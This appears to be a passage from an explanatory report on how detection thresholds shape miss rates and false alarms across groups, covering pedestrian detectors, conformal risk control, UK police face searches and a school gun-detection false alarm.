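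Lowering the threshold below 10% would find everyone in this example, but each additional person found would come with nine false alarms. That is too many for a developer who considers a miss as bad as five false alarms. A developer who lowers the threshold anyway, or lowers it only on unlit streets, must think either that a miss is worse than five false alarms or that giving people an equal chance of being detected justifies the extra false alarms. A cost matrix that lists only classes cannot represent the second reason.

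The gap between two groups can also depend on the threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from the EuroCity Persons recordings. Among other groups, they compared people whose legs were straight and close together, as when standing still, with people whose legs were apart or bent. The results below are for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector.

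| Threshold | Miss rate, everyone | Extra misses, legs together (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 12.1 |
| 0.50 | 27.5% | 14.8 |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 15.7 |

An engineer who raises this detector's threshold to reduce false alarms will also widen the gap for people standing still, even without intending to. A gap measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the gap at another. The gap does not have to be so large, since Cascade R-CNN, the best detector in the comparison, had a gap of only 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.75, where its overall miss rate was 10.8%.

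### Setting a threshold to guarantee a miss rate

Developers can also choose an acceptable miss rate first and derive the threshold from it. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which a detector found all 348 clearly visible pedestrians near the car. They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs. The threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design, so developers have to set it again each time they retrain. Seven of the detectors missed at least one pedestrian even at 0.01, the lowest threshold in the study. Even the best result included about one false alarm unrelated to any pedestrian for every two images.

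Finding all 348 people in the test images does not guarantee finding the next one. A statistical method called conformal risk control provides a guarantee for new images, and Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, adapted it to object detectors. The developer chooses a budget α, such as missing 20% of the objects in an image on average, and sets aside n labelled images that played no part in training. If L_i(t) is the share of objects that the detector misses in image i at threshold t, the method picks the highest threshold for which

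[L_1(t) + L_2(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the loss on the next image in the worst case, where the detector misses everything in it. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, the losses can add up to at most 19.

The guarantee follows from a comparison with a hypothetical developer who also has the labels for the next image, and who picks the highest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 images within the budget. If the images are all random draws from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new image is also within the budget. The real developer has to assume the largest possible loss on that image, and so never picks a higher threshold than the hypothetical developer. A lower threshold cannot cause more misses, so the real developer's expected loss is within the budget too.

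The method works with any detector, and the guarantee holds however small n is, provided that some threshold satisfies the inequality. But it does not limit false alarms. Taylor and colleagues measured these with a miss budget of 20%, counting vehicles as well as people. On DAWN, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night-time thresholds brought misses back within the budget, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

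A miss budget of 20% is already generous, although a car captures many images of the same person and so has more chances to detect them. A much stricter budget would have been impossible, because the detector never proposed a box for 11% to 18% of the objects. With cost-based rules, developers decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and accept the miss rate that results. With a miss budget, they set the miss rate directly and accept the resulting number of false alarms. Taylor and colleagues plan to combine the two by applying the developer's chosen cost ratio unless it would cause more misses than the budget allows, in which case they would raise the ratio.

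For a car, it is a strong assumption that all images come from the same pool, because fog can last for hours. A threshold calibrated on mixed weather gives no guarantee for a drive in fog. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on DAWN, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. A separate threshold for fog would help only if the car could detect fog, and their attempts to do this from the camera images alone failed.

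How the method counts misses also matters. Andéol and colleagues give an image with no objects in it a loss of zero. If half of the calibration images show empty roads, a budget of 20% allows the detector to miss, on average, 40% of the objects in the others. Because the loss is averaged over images, missing one person who is alone in a picture counts as much as missing everyone in a crowd of twenty.

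### When the average hides a group

The guarantee also allows large differences between groups. Suppose 95% of pedestrians are adults, of whom a detector misses 8%, and 5% are children, of whom it misses 48%. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 48% = 10%, so the detector meets a 10% limit while missing nearly half of the children. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, and adds that the method cannot detect the problem. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes average guarantees as insufficient for high-stakes decisions in areas such as healthcare.

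The obvious remedy is to calibrate a threshold on each group separately. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that this gives each group its own guarantee, but only if the group has enough examples. The extra 1 in the formula means that n + 1 must be at least 1/α, where α is the budget. If each person counts as one example, a budget of 5% requires at least 19 people from the group, and with exactly 19 the detector must find all of them. With the three or so wheelchair users whom Fernández Llorca and colleagues found in CityPersons, the strictest possible budget is 25%. No fixed rule that relies only on the group's own examples can avoid this limit in general, although methods that borrow information from other groups might.

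A developer may also want a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average over possible calibration sets. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which keeps the error rate below a limit with high probability. It sorts the scores that the detector gives to people in held-out images and uses one of those scores as the threshold. If the threshold is the lowest score among 59 people, there is a 95% chance that the true miss rate is at most 5%, since 0.95^59 is about 0.05. By the same reasoning, a detector that found all 348 of Feifel and colleagues' pedestrians might still miss up to about 0.9% of such people.

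People also belong to several groups at once, such as children and pedestrians on unlit streets. Splitting the data into every combination of groups would leave very few examples in each. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate each overlapping group separately and accept any answer that passes the threshold of at least one group. For a detector with a single score per box, this means using the lowest threshold for everyone. Every group keeps its guarantee, and the car doesn't need to identify who belongs to which group. But the group hardest to detect determines the number of false alarms for the whole street. If Taylor and colleagues had applied their lowest night-time threshold to every drive, they could have expected at least 43 false alarms per image at night.

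## Which pedestrians are missed more often?

A developer who wants a separate guarantee for each group first has to know which groups the detector tends to miss. Researchers run finished detectors on street images, label the people in them by skin tone, age, sex or posture, and count how many of each group the detectors find. They have repeatedly found that detectors miss children more often than adults. Later tests have not confirmed a reported gap by skin tone, although it attracted more publicity.

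### Skin tone

In an influential early study, Wilson and colleagues measured how pedestrian detection differed by skin type and tried to narrow the gap with loss weights. They sorted pedestrians in BDD100K by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how skin reacts to sunlight, and compared types 1 to 3 with types 4 to 6. Even the same annotator gave different answers at different times on small pictures, so the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

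The study reported that average precision was consistently 4 to 10 points lower for the darker-skinned group. The gap depended heavily on how closely a detector's box had to match the annotator's. For eight detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, the average score at the strict overlap threshold of 0.75 was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors seem to have found both groups about equally well but drawn less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

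The test included only 100 darker-skinned people, too few to confirm a gap of this size. Wilson and colleagues calculate that, with 95% confidence, a score measured on n people is within √(ln 20 / n) of its true value, which is 17 percentage points for n = 100.

Their appendix gives a further reason for doubt. Because the COCO-trained detectors were not trained on BDD100K, Wilson and colleagues could also test them on its training images, which show about seven times as many labelled people. There the gap disappeared, with an average precision of 56.2 for lighter-skinned people and 57.6 for darker-skinned people. When the researchers excluded partly hidden people, a one-point gap in the original direction returned.

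In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. They measured miss rates, which bear more directly on safety than average precision does. The first version of the paper reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians, and the press repeated the figure. Later versions report average miss rates of 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 points in the other direction.

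It is unclear what caused the change. The introduction to one revised version still mentioned significant bias by age and skin tone just before the new finding that skin tone made little difference, so the authors seem to have updated the numbers but not all of the text.

The small average gap also hides differences between detectors. All four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. Three of the four detectors designed to detect pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points.

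The corrected result agrees with Wilson and colleagues' appendix, but the two are not independent. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K, and their counts of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people are identical to those for Wilson and colleagues' training images. The two teams used different sets of detectors and found little or no gap among what appear to be the same people, all of them large in the picture and filmed in American cities. This is reasonable evidence against a large gap for people close to the car, but it does not show how well detectors find people who are further away or live elsewhere.

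Later papers repeat the older claims. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) describes Li and colleagues as finding that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues for a higher miss rate and for lower precision in poor light. But Wilson and colleagues measured precision, not misses, and their detector scored higher on darker-skinned people at night, although there were only 15 of them.

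Face detection may be different. Moussi and colleagues report that earlier studies tend to find that it works less well for darker-skinned people. One possible reason is that a face is mostly skin, whereas a pedestrian in a winter coat shows very little.

### Children, and women at night

Li and colleagues' main finding concerns age. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults.

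| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |

The best detectors in the table have by far the largest ratio between the miss rates for children and adults, though their gaps in percentage points fall between the extremes. Cascade R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults. PRNet missed children only 1.4 times as often, but it missed nearly half of the adults. Judging fairness by the ratio alone would therefore favour PRNet, even though a child is much safer in front of a car that uses Cascade R-CNN.

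The gap between children and adults is the best replicated. It was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. An earlier study, by Brandao in 2019, found that older detectors, which did not use deep learning, missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

The test images contained 19,524 labelled adults but only 591 children, so Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance had distorted their result. They randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults and found almost the same gaps, as expected, because a random sample of adults has about the same miss rate as all of them. The gap therefore does not depend on the number of adults in the test, but this check cannot show whether detectors miss children because they saw too few of them in training.

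The detectors missed more pedestrians in every group at night. The miss rate rose from 18.8% to 37.7% for adults and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children, which widened the gap between them from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points. The night figure for children is based on only 71 children, so the widening is much less certain than the gap itself.

The average gap between children and adults was about the same in rain (21.6 points) as without it (21.3 points). A later version of the paper suggests that rain may reduce the bias, because the gap was no longer statistically significant for three detectors. But the percentages suggest that the rainy images contained only about 20 children, and with so few, even a large gap can fail a significance test. The conclusion about contrast also changed between versions. An earlier version reported that low contrast made detection less fair to children and women,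 but the later one found no clear pattern in overall detection and the largest gaps at medium contrast.

The evidence is less clear for women. By day, the detectors missed men and women almost equally often (17.24% and 17.32%). At night, they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women. All eight detectors missed women more often at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. Brandao had also found a slightly higher miss rate for women, which gives some support to the idea that detectors miss women more often, but the effect of darkness needs testing on other night-time recordings. Women are shorter on average, but height alone is unlikely to explain a gap that is absent by day. Differences in clothing or in where men and women walk after dark might contribute.

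### How much of the gap is due to size?

Li and colleagues found that children's bounding boxes tended to be small, as did those of people the detectors missed. Size is therefore a likely cause of the gap, though this finding does not show how much of the gap size explains.

Size alone could produce a gap between children and adults. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people who are less than 100 pixels tall in the image and 5% of everyone else, whatever their age. If 20% of adults and 70% of children are below 100 pixels, the detector misses 12% of the adults and 29.5% of the children. The gap is 17.5 points, even though the detector is equally likely to find a child and an adult who appear the same size.

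A person's size in the picture depends on both body height and distance from the camera. If the children in the test images stood further away than the adults, distance would be a confounder, meaning a separate factor that differs between the groups and also affects the result. The measured gap would then be larger than the gap between children and adults standing at the same distance. Body height is not a confounder in this sense, because being short is part of being a young child.

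Pathiraja and colleagues argue that real photographs cannot separate such factors. Nobody can photograph the same street twice with only the pedestrian's build or the fog's density changed. They therefore tested a detector in the driving simulator Carla, with ten types of pedestrian and several levels of fog and darkness, alongside tests on real photographs. Detection depended on the distance to the pedestrian, the severity of the weather and the mix of people in the scene. An experimenter can control all of these in a simulator, but the results are useful only if detectors respond to simulated people as they do to real ones.

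With real images, researchers could compare only children and adults of the same height in pixels. This would show whether a detector handles similar pictures alike, but the people in those pictures would not be equally safe. The calculation by Feifel and colleagues shows why. For a car travelling at v metres per second, they put the distance needed to stop, in metres, at

2 + 4 + v² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) + 0.4v

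The 2 is a safety margin and the 4 is the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. The next term is the braking distance on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and the last is how far the car travels during 0.4 seconds of processing. At 30 km/h, with the last two terms rounded up to whole metres, the total is 22 metres, the distance at which a 1.7-metre adult appears about 190 pixels tall.

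A child one metre tall reaches that height in the image only when about 13 metres away, which is too close for a car travelling at 30 km/h to stop in time. By the same formula, the car would have to be travelling at a little under 20 km/h to stop within that distance.

### Is a gap explained by size unfair to children?

If size explained the whole gap, a developer could argue that the detector is not unfair to children. It responds to pixels, and a very short adult fares no better than a child of the same height. Nobody decided to disadvantage children, and calling the gap a bias could mislead engineers into collecting more pictures of children when they need a sharper camera. Some of the gap will also remain whatever they do, because every camera has a distance at which it can make out an adult but not a toddler.

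However, pedestrians need the car to notice them in time to stop, and treating equal pixels equally does not ensure that. Children cannot change their height. Steps at a building's entrance are the same for everyone, but they still keep wheelchair users out. Designers also chose many of the conditions that cause a detector to miss short pedestrians, including the camera's resolution, how far the network shrinks the image and how fast the car drives.

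The second argument is more convincing where body height causes the gap. Knowing the cause helps engineers choose a remedy, and it may affect how much we blame them, but it does not make children safer. The developer has a better case for any part of the gap that arises because the children in the test images stood further away than the adults. A child and an adult in the same place might then be at similar risk.

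Even if the gap is unfair, closing it does not necessarily justify every sacrifice. Driving at 20 km/h everywhere would give the car time to detect more children, but it would also slow down everyone on board, so somebody has to decide where the lower speed is worth it. The lower speed is easier to justify outside a primary school than on a main road with barriers.

### Posture, viewing angle and hidden legs

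Pedestrians differ in posture as well as in age, sex and skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture because the EuroCity Persons recordings include the positions of 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows. A program could use these points to sort the pedestrians by posture, without anyone having to guess their age or ethnicity.

At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. They missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow, who may be holding a phone or pushing something. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people with their backs to it. This matters because people seen from the side are often crossing the road.

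Hidden body parts had a much larger effect. A hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, an ear or the nose. A typical case is a person standing behind a parked car with only the upper body showing, and the same car would hide most of a small child.

Most of these gaps grow as the threshold rises, as does the gap for people standing with their legs together. The table shows the results for Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the comparison. The last three columns give the extra misses in percentage points.

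| Threshold | Miss rate, everyone | Straight elbows | Side view instead of back | Right knee hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 5.63% | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.50 | 8.14% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.75 | 10.80% | 3.4 | 4.1 | 12.6 |

The overall miss rate rises ninefold from the lowest threshold to the highest, and the gaps between groups grow roughly in proportion. The threshold of zero in the top row is unusable for driving because it keeps every box the detector proposes, however doubtful. A developer who chooses the highest threshold, in the bottom row, accepts more missed pedestrians in exchange for fewer false alarms, and those missed are disproportionately people whose legs are hidden.

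The same threshold can affect detectors very differently. ALFNet's miss rate rose from 7.2% at a threshold of zero to 60.6% at 0.75. The gap between groups of pedestrians can also shrink as the threshold rises. The small general-purpose version of YOLOv12 missed people standing with their legs together 13.8 percentage points more often than others at 0.5, but 12.6 points more often at 0.75, where it missed 62% of all pedestrians.

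Further training on pedestrians did not help every group. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained this small YOLOv12 on CityPersons, the extra misses for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75. But compared with people seen from behind, the extra misses for people seen from the side rose from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

Size does not seem to explain the gaps by posture. When the researchers repeated their tests on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total, the average gaps for legs, elbows and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points. Something else about the scene might still explain them. For example, people who stand still may be more likely to wait in groups or beside traffic lights. The gaps for straight elbows and for legs held together appeared in every detector, but all the images come from one European collection, so these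 findings need checking on images from elsewhere. The finding that detectors miss partly hidden people is better supported, because Braun and colleagues and many others have also reported it.

### Whom the tests leave out

All these miss rates cover only the people whom the researchers decided to count. Li and colleagues followed the usual "reasonable" standard, which includes pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and have little or nothing hidden. For CityPersons, at least 65% of the person must be visible. Researchers have good reasons for such filters. Annotators cannot reliably judge the age of a tiny, blurred figure, and comparing detectors on people whom nobody could find would be uninformative.

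A minimum height in pixels excludes children at shorter distances than adults. In a Cityscapes image, a 1.7-metre adult shrinks to 50 pixels at about 84 metres and a one-metre child at about 49 metres, so between those distances the test includes adults but not small children. The children it includes therefore tend to be nearer to the camera, and the published gap probably understates the difference in miss rates between children and adults at the same distance.

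The visibility limit removes people behind parked cars and people in groups, even if they are directly in front of the vehicle. To find such people, Feifel and colleagues used the pixel labels in Cityscapes to work out what, if anything, was hiding each of the 2,549 pedestrians in the test images. They classed 348 as clearly visible and close to the car, 1,269 as clearly visible but further away, and 932 as hidden by objects, other people or both. They also separated false alarms into harmless and disruptive ones. A second box around a real pedestrian hardly matters, since the car has to avoid that spot anyway. A "ghost" box on an empty road, however, could make the car brake unnecessarily.

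The table shows the log-average miss rates of their four network designs, averaged over 11 training runs per design. In the last column, only ghost boxes count as false alarms.

| Design | Usual test | Near pedestrians | Near pedestrians, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

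FPN-ResNet-50 comes last in the usual test but second for near pedestrians, whom the car is most likely to hit. The differences for near pedestrians are small compared with the variation between training runs, so it may not be the second-best design for them. But a developer who picks a network by its score in the usual test is mainly selecting for how well it finds people in the distance.

The new test's limit of 190 pixels is still based on an adult 1.7 metres tall, so a one-metre child counts as near only within about 13 metres. At 18 metres the child counts as background, even though a car travelling at 30 km/h could not brake in time. Feifel and colleagues expect depth information to improve the separation. A limit in metres would also be the same for children and adults.

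### Newer systems and wheelchair users

Most of these results come from detectors that use a single camera image. Lidar does not depend on daylight, so a car with lidar might have smaller gaps at night. A small child still reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult, though. Comparable figures by age or sex are hard to find for lidar-only pedestrian detectors such as *TriBand-BEV* (2026).

Some newer research examines whether a system treats people equally once it has detected them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether general-purpose models that process language, or language and images, give way to pedestrians. Human drivers are known to have racial and gender biases when deciding whether to give way. A car with such a bias could detect everyone equally well and still leave some people waiting longer at the kerb.

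Researchers know least about wheelchair users. Liu and colleagues note that the major driving datasets do not distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), an earlier collection of more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames covers only indoor settings such as hospitals.

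Liu and colleagues ran their own tests outdoors, but the results don't measure how often detectors miss pedestrians in traffic. They trained their detectors on the same few wheelchairs, walkers and canes that appear in the test images. The detectors also had to tell nine categories apart, so labelling a wheelchair user as an ordinary pedestrian lowered a detector's score.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 images to test whether software can recognise different types of wheelchair, so that automated vehicles can accommodate their users. Their models did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. The study did not test whether the models can detect a wheelchair user on the road.

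Current driving datasets contain far too few wheelchair users to measure how often they are missed. Estimating their miss rate to within 10 percentage points would require about 300 wheelchair users, according to Wilson and colleagues' formula. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found roughly 60 in six datasets combined.

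## Who is affected when a face-matching or weapon-detection threshold is moved?

No threshold for a police face search is cautious for everybody, because a more sensitive setting protects possible victims by exposing more innocent people to suspicion. A miss may leave a violent offender free to attack someone else, while a false alarm may lead officers to question or arrest a person who had nothing to do with the crime. People whose photographs are in the database usually hope that a search will pass over them. When a car's software looks for pedestrians, such as a wheelchair user crossing the road, most of the harm comes from misses, so a lower threshold is the cautious choice, even if it gives passengers a jerkier ride.

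### Searching a database for a face

Police across the UK run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person (the probe image), perhaps from a shop's security camera. The software scores its similarity to the stored photographs and returns the closest ones that reach the threshold. A trained operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigating officer.

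A false match affects someone in the database who resembles the person in the probe image. It does not affect the person in the image, whom the police have still not identified. Everyone in the database has been in custody at some point, but that does not make them guilty of this crime or any other.

Misses mainly affect victims, but they also affect missing people, whom police use the system to identify and who may badly want to be found. In 2025 the police inspectorate considered misses serious enough to recommend that forces search available databases before closing any investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported. But when the system misses a suspect, detectives still have witnesses, fingerprints and phone records, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian may have only a second or two to correct its mistake.

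### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned tests of the software in winter 2023 from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the version in the Police National Database. The probe images showed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

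In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and recall is the share of these searches that found it. In another 3,914, the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. The false positive identification rate is

searches that return at least one candidate / all searches for people who are not in the database

A list of ten wrong people therefore counts the same as a list of one. The probability that a given match is wrong differs from this rate because it also depends on how often police search for people who are not in the database.

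| Threshold | Recall, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The false positive rate also varied with age and was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for the oldest group.

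The press reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That ratio is very imprecise, because the standard error of the rate for white women is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if the software had falsely matched only one of the 168 white volunteers. But the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The ratio alone is also misleading, as it was for children and adults on the road. It rises from about 5 at a threshold of 0.70 to about 100 at 0.80, even though Black women are much less likely to be falsely matched at 0.80.

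The Home Office's summary doesn't break these rates down by group. It reports recall of over 99% at the setting police use, and adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups. In the laboratory's results, recall reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same test, police were using a setting at which the differences between groups are large.

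The rates themselves do not carry over to real searches. The police database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, so each search is more likely to find a lookalike. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a rate of 2.7% in the test would become about 94%. But the volunteers' pictures were sharp and mostly taken from the front, while a blurred face from a security camera may score low against everyone, including the right person. The mix of people in the database also matters, because most false matches come from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image.

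### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. The council's documents record that this greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a tactic that had been effective now produced little of use, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

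Whether that was reasonable depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. In every 100 searches, 42 that would have returned at least one candidate now returned none. A detective might see all 42 as lost leads, while a civil liberties campaigner might think each one spared innocent people from police attention. The published percentages don't show who is right because they count correct and false matches together.

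On the laboratory's photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 kept more than nine in ten correct matches. If real searches had behaved the same way, no more than about 15 of the original 56 could have found the right person, because with more, at least 14 would have survived the change. The other 41 or so would have returned only wrong people. Real pictures are worse, however, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. Police could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches and counting how many were right.

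The Home Office defends the system by saying that no one acts on a match alone. Trained operators and investigators must review each result and look for other evidence, and the police treat a match as a lead to investigate. On this view, the chance of identifying a rapist justifies the few minutes an operator spends on a false match. Wilding and Boffey also report that, by November 2025, forces knew of no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of this database.

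Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match, so that record is less reassuring than it sounds. The association of elected police and crime commissioners (APCC, 2025) attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He also pointed out that false matches waste police time.

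Fussey's question makes the trade-off too stark, since the higher threshold still produced some leads, and a better algorithm might produce more. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the manufacturer's reply that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. But in autumn 2024 the forces had only the old algorithm. To get more leads, they chose to accept more false matches, which fell disproportionately on women, young people and ethnic minorities.

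The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, was not told at the time. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, and asked for urgent clarification. The ICO later audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

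### Does the human check work?

The Home Office's defence depends on what officers do with a match, so it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Others did not always make enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results and acted inappropriately. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

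These findings mean that a force choosing a threshold cannot count every false match as a few wasted minutes, although they do not show that the human check usually fails. In the threshold formula, the harm from a false alarm is an average over the many matches that an operator rejects and the few that lead to an arrest. Better operator training lowers that average and makes a lower threshold easier to defend. According to McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, police in Jacksonville, Florida, went wrong at the human check because they treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

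According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-matching software, the inspectors reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If that percentage measures the same thing as the earlier ones, the system now returns candidates more often than it did before the chiefs raised the threshold. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold.

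The replacement algorithm is late. In December 2025, the government expected to test it in police work early in 2026. The Home Office now promises it to forces from 2027 in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November. It also plans independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court order against a force that breaks the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable.

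### A packet of crisps in Baltimore County

Some schools use software that searches camera images for guns. In October 2025, a system made by Omnilert reported a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A 16-year-old student had been eating crisps there after football practice, and the software had apparently mistaken the crumpled packet for a weapon. Armed police handcuffed and searched him but found no gun.

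According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff had reviewed the alert before the search and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, who had not realised this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. The student was still handcuffed because the cancellation did not reach everyone who was acting on the alert. Omnilert maintained that its process had worked as intended, since the system is designed to pass possible threats to people for verification.

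A higher threshold might have prevented the alert, but it might also miss a real gun partly hidden by a sleeve. Because guns are rare in schools, even a small increase in sensitivity can cause many more false alarms. Suppose a school's cameras record 100,000 objects in people's hands each year, one of which is a gun. At a high threshold, the software finds 90% of guns and mistakes one in 10,000 other objects for a gun, which gives about 10 false alarms a year. At a lower threshold, it finds 95% of guns but gives about 100 false alarms a year. Over 20 years, the lower threshold would find one more gun and cause about 1,800 more false alarms.

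If a security guard dismisses each false alarm after glancing at a picture, the school might reasonably accept them. If each one brings armed officers to a teenager, the lower threshold is much harder to defend, since a nervous officer or a sudden movement could lead to a shooting. The school therefore cannot choose a sensible threshold without knowing who will respond and how. Waiting for a guard's confirmation also delays the response to a real weapon, but only slightly if the guard can answer within seconds.

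The same rarity can make an error rate look tiny. Bot Mutiny also covers a trial of live face matching in Western Australia that scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate. The rate per face is more informative for passers-by, while an officer deciding how much to trust an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong.

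### Should the threshold differ by group?

If the software produces more false matches for some groups, police could require a higher score for those groups. The National Physical Laboratory's results show what this might achieve. Each cell in the table gives recall, followed by the false positive rate.

| Group | At 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.7% / 0.04% | 96.9% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.0% |
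| Asian | 99.4% / 4.0% | 99.2% / 0.2% | 97.9% / 0.0% |
| Black | 99.2% / 5.5% | 96.8% / 0.6% | 86.9% / 0.0% |

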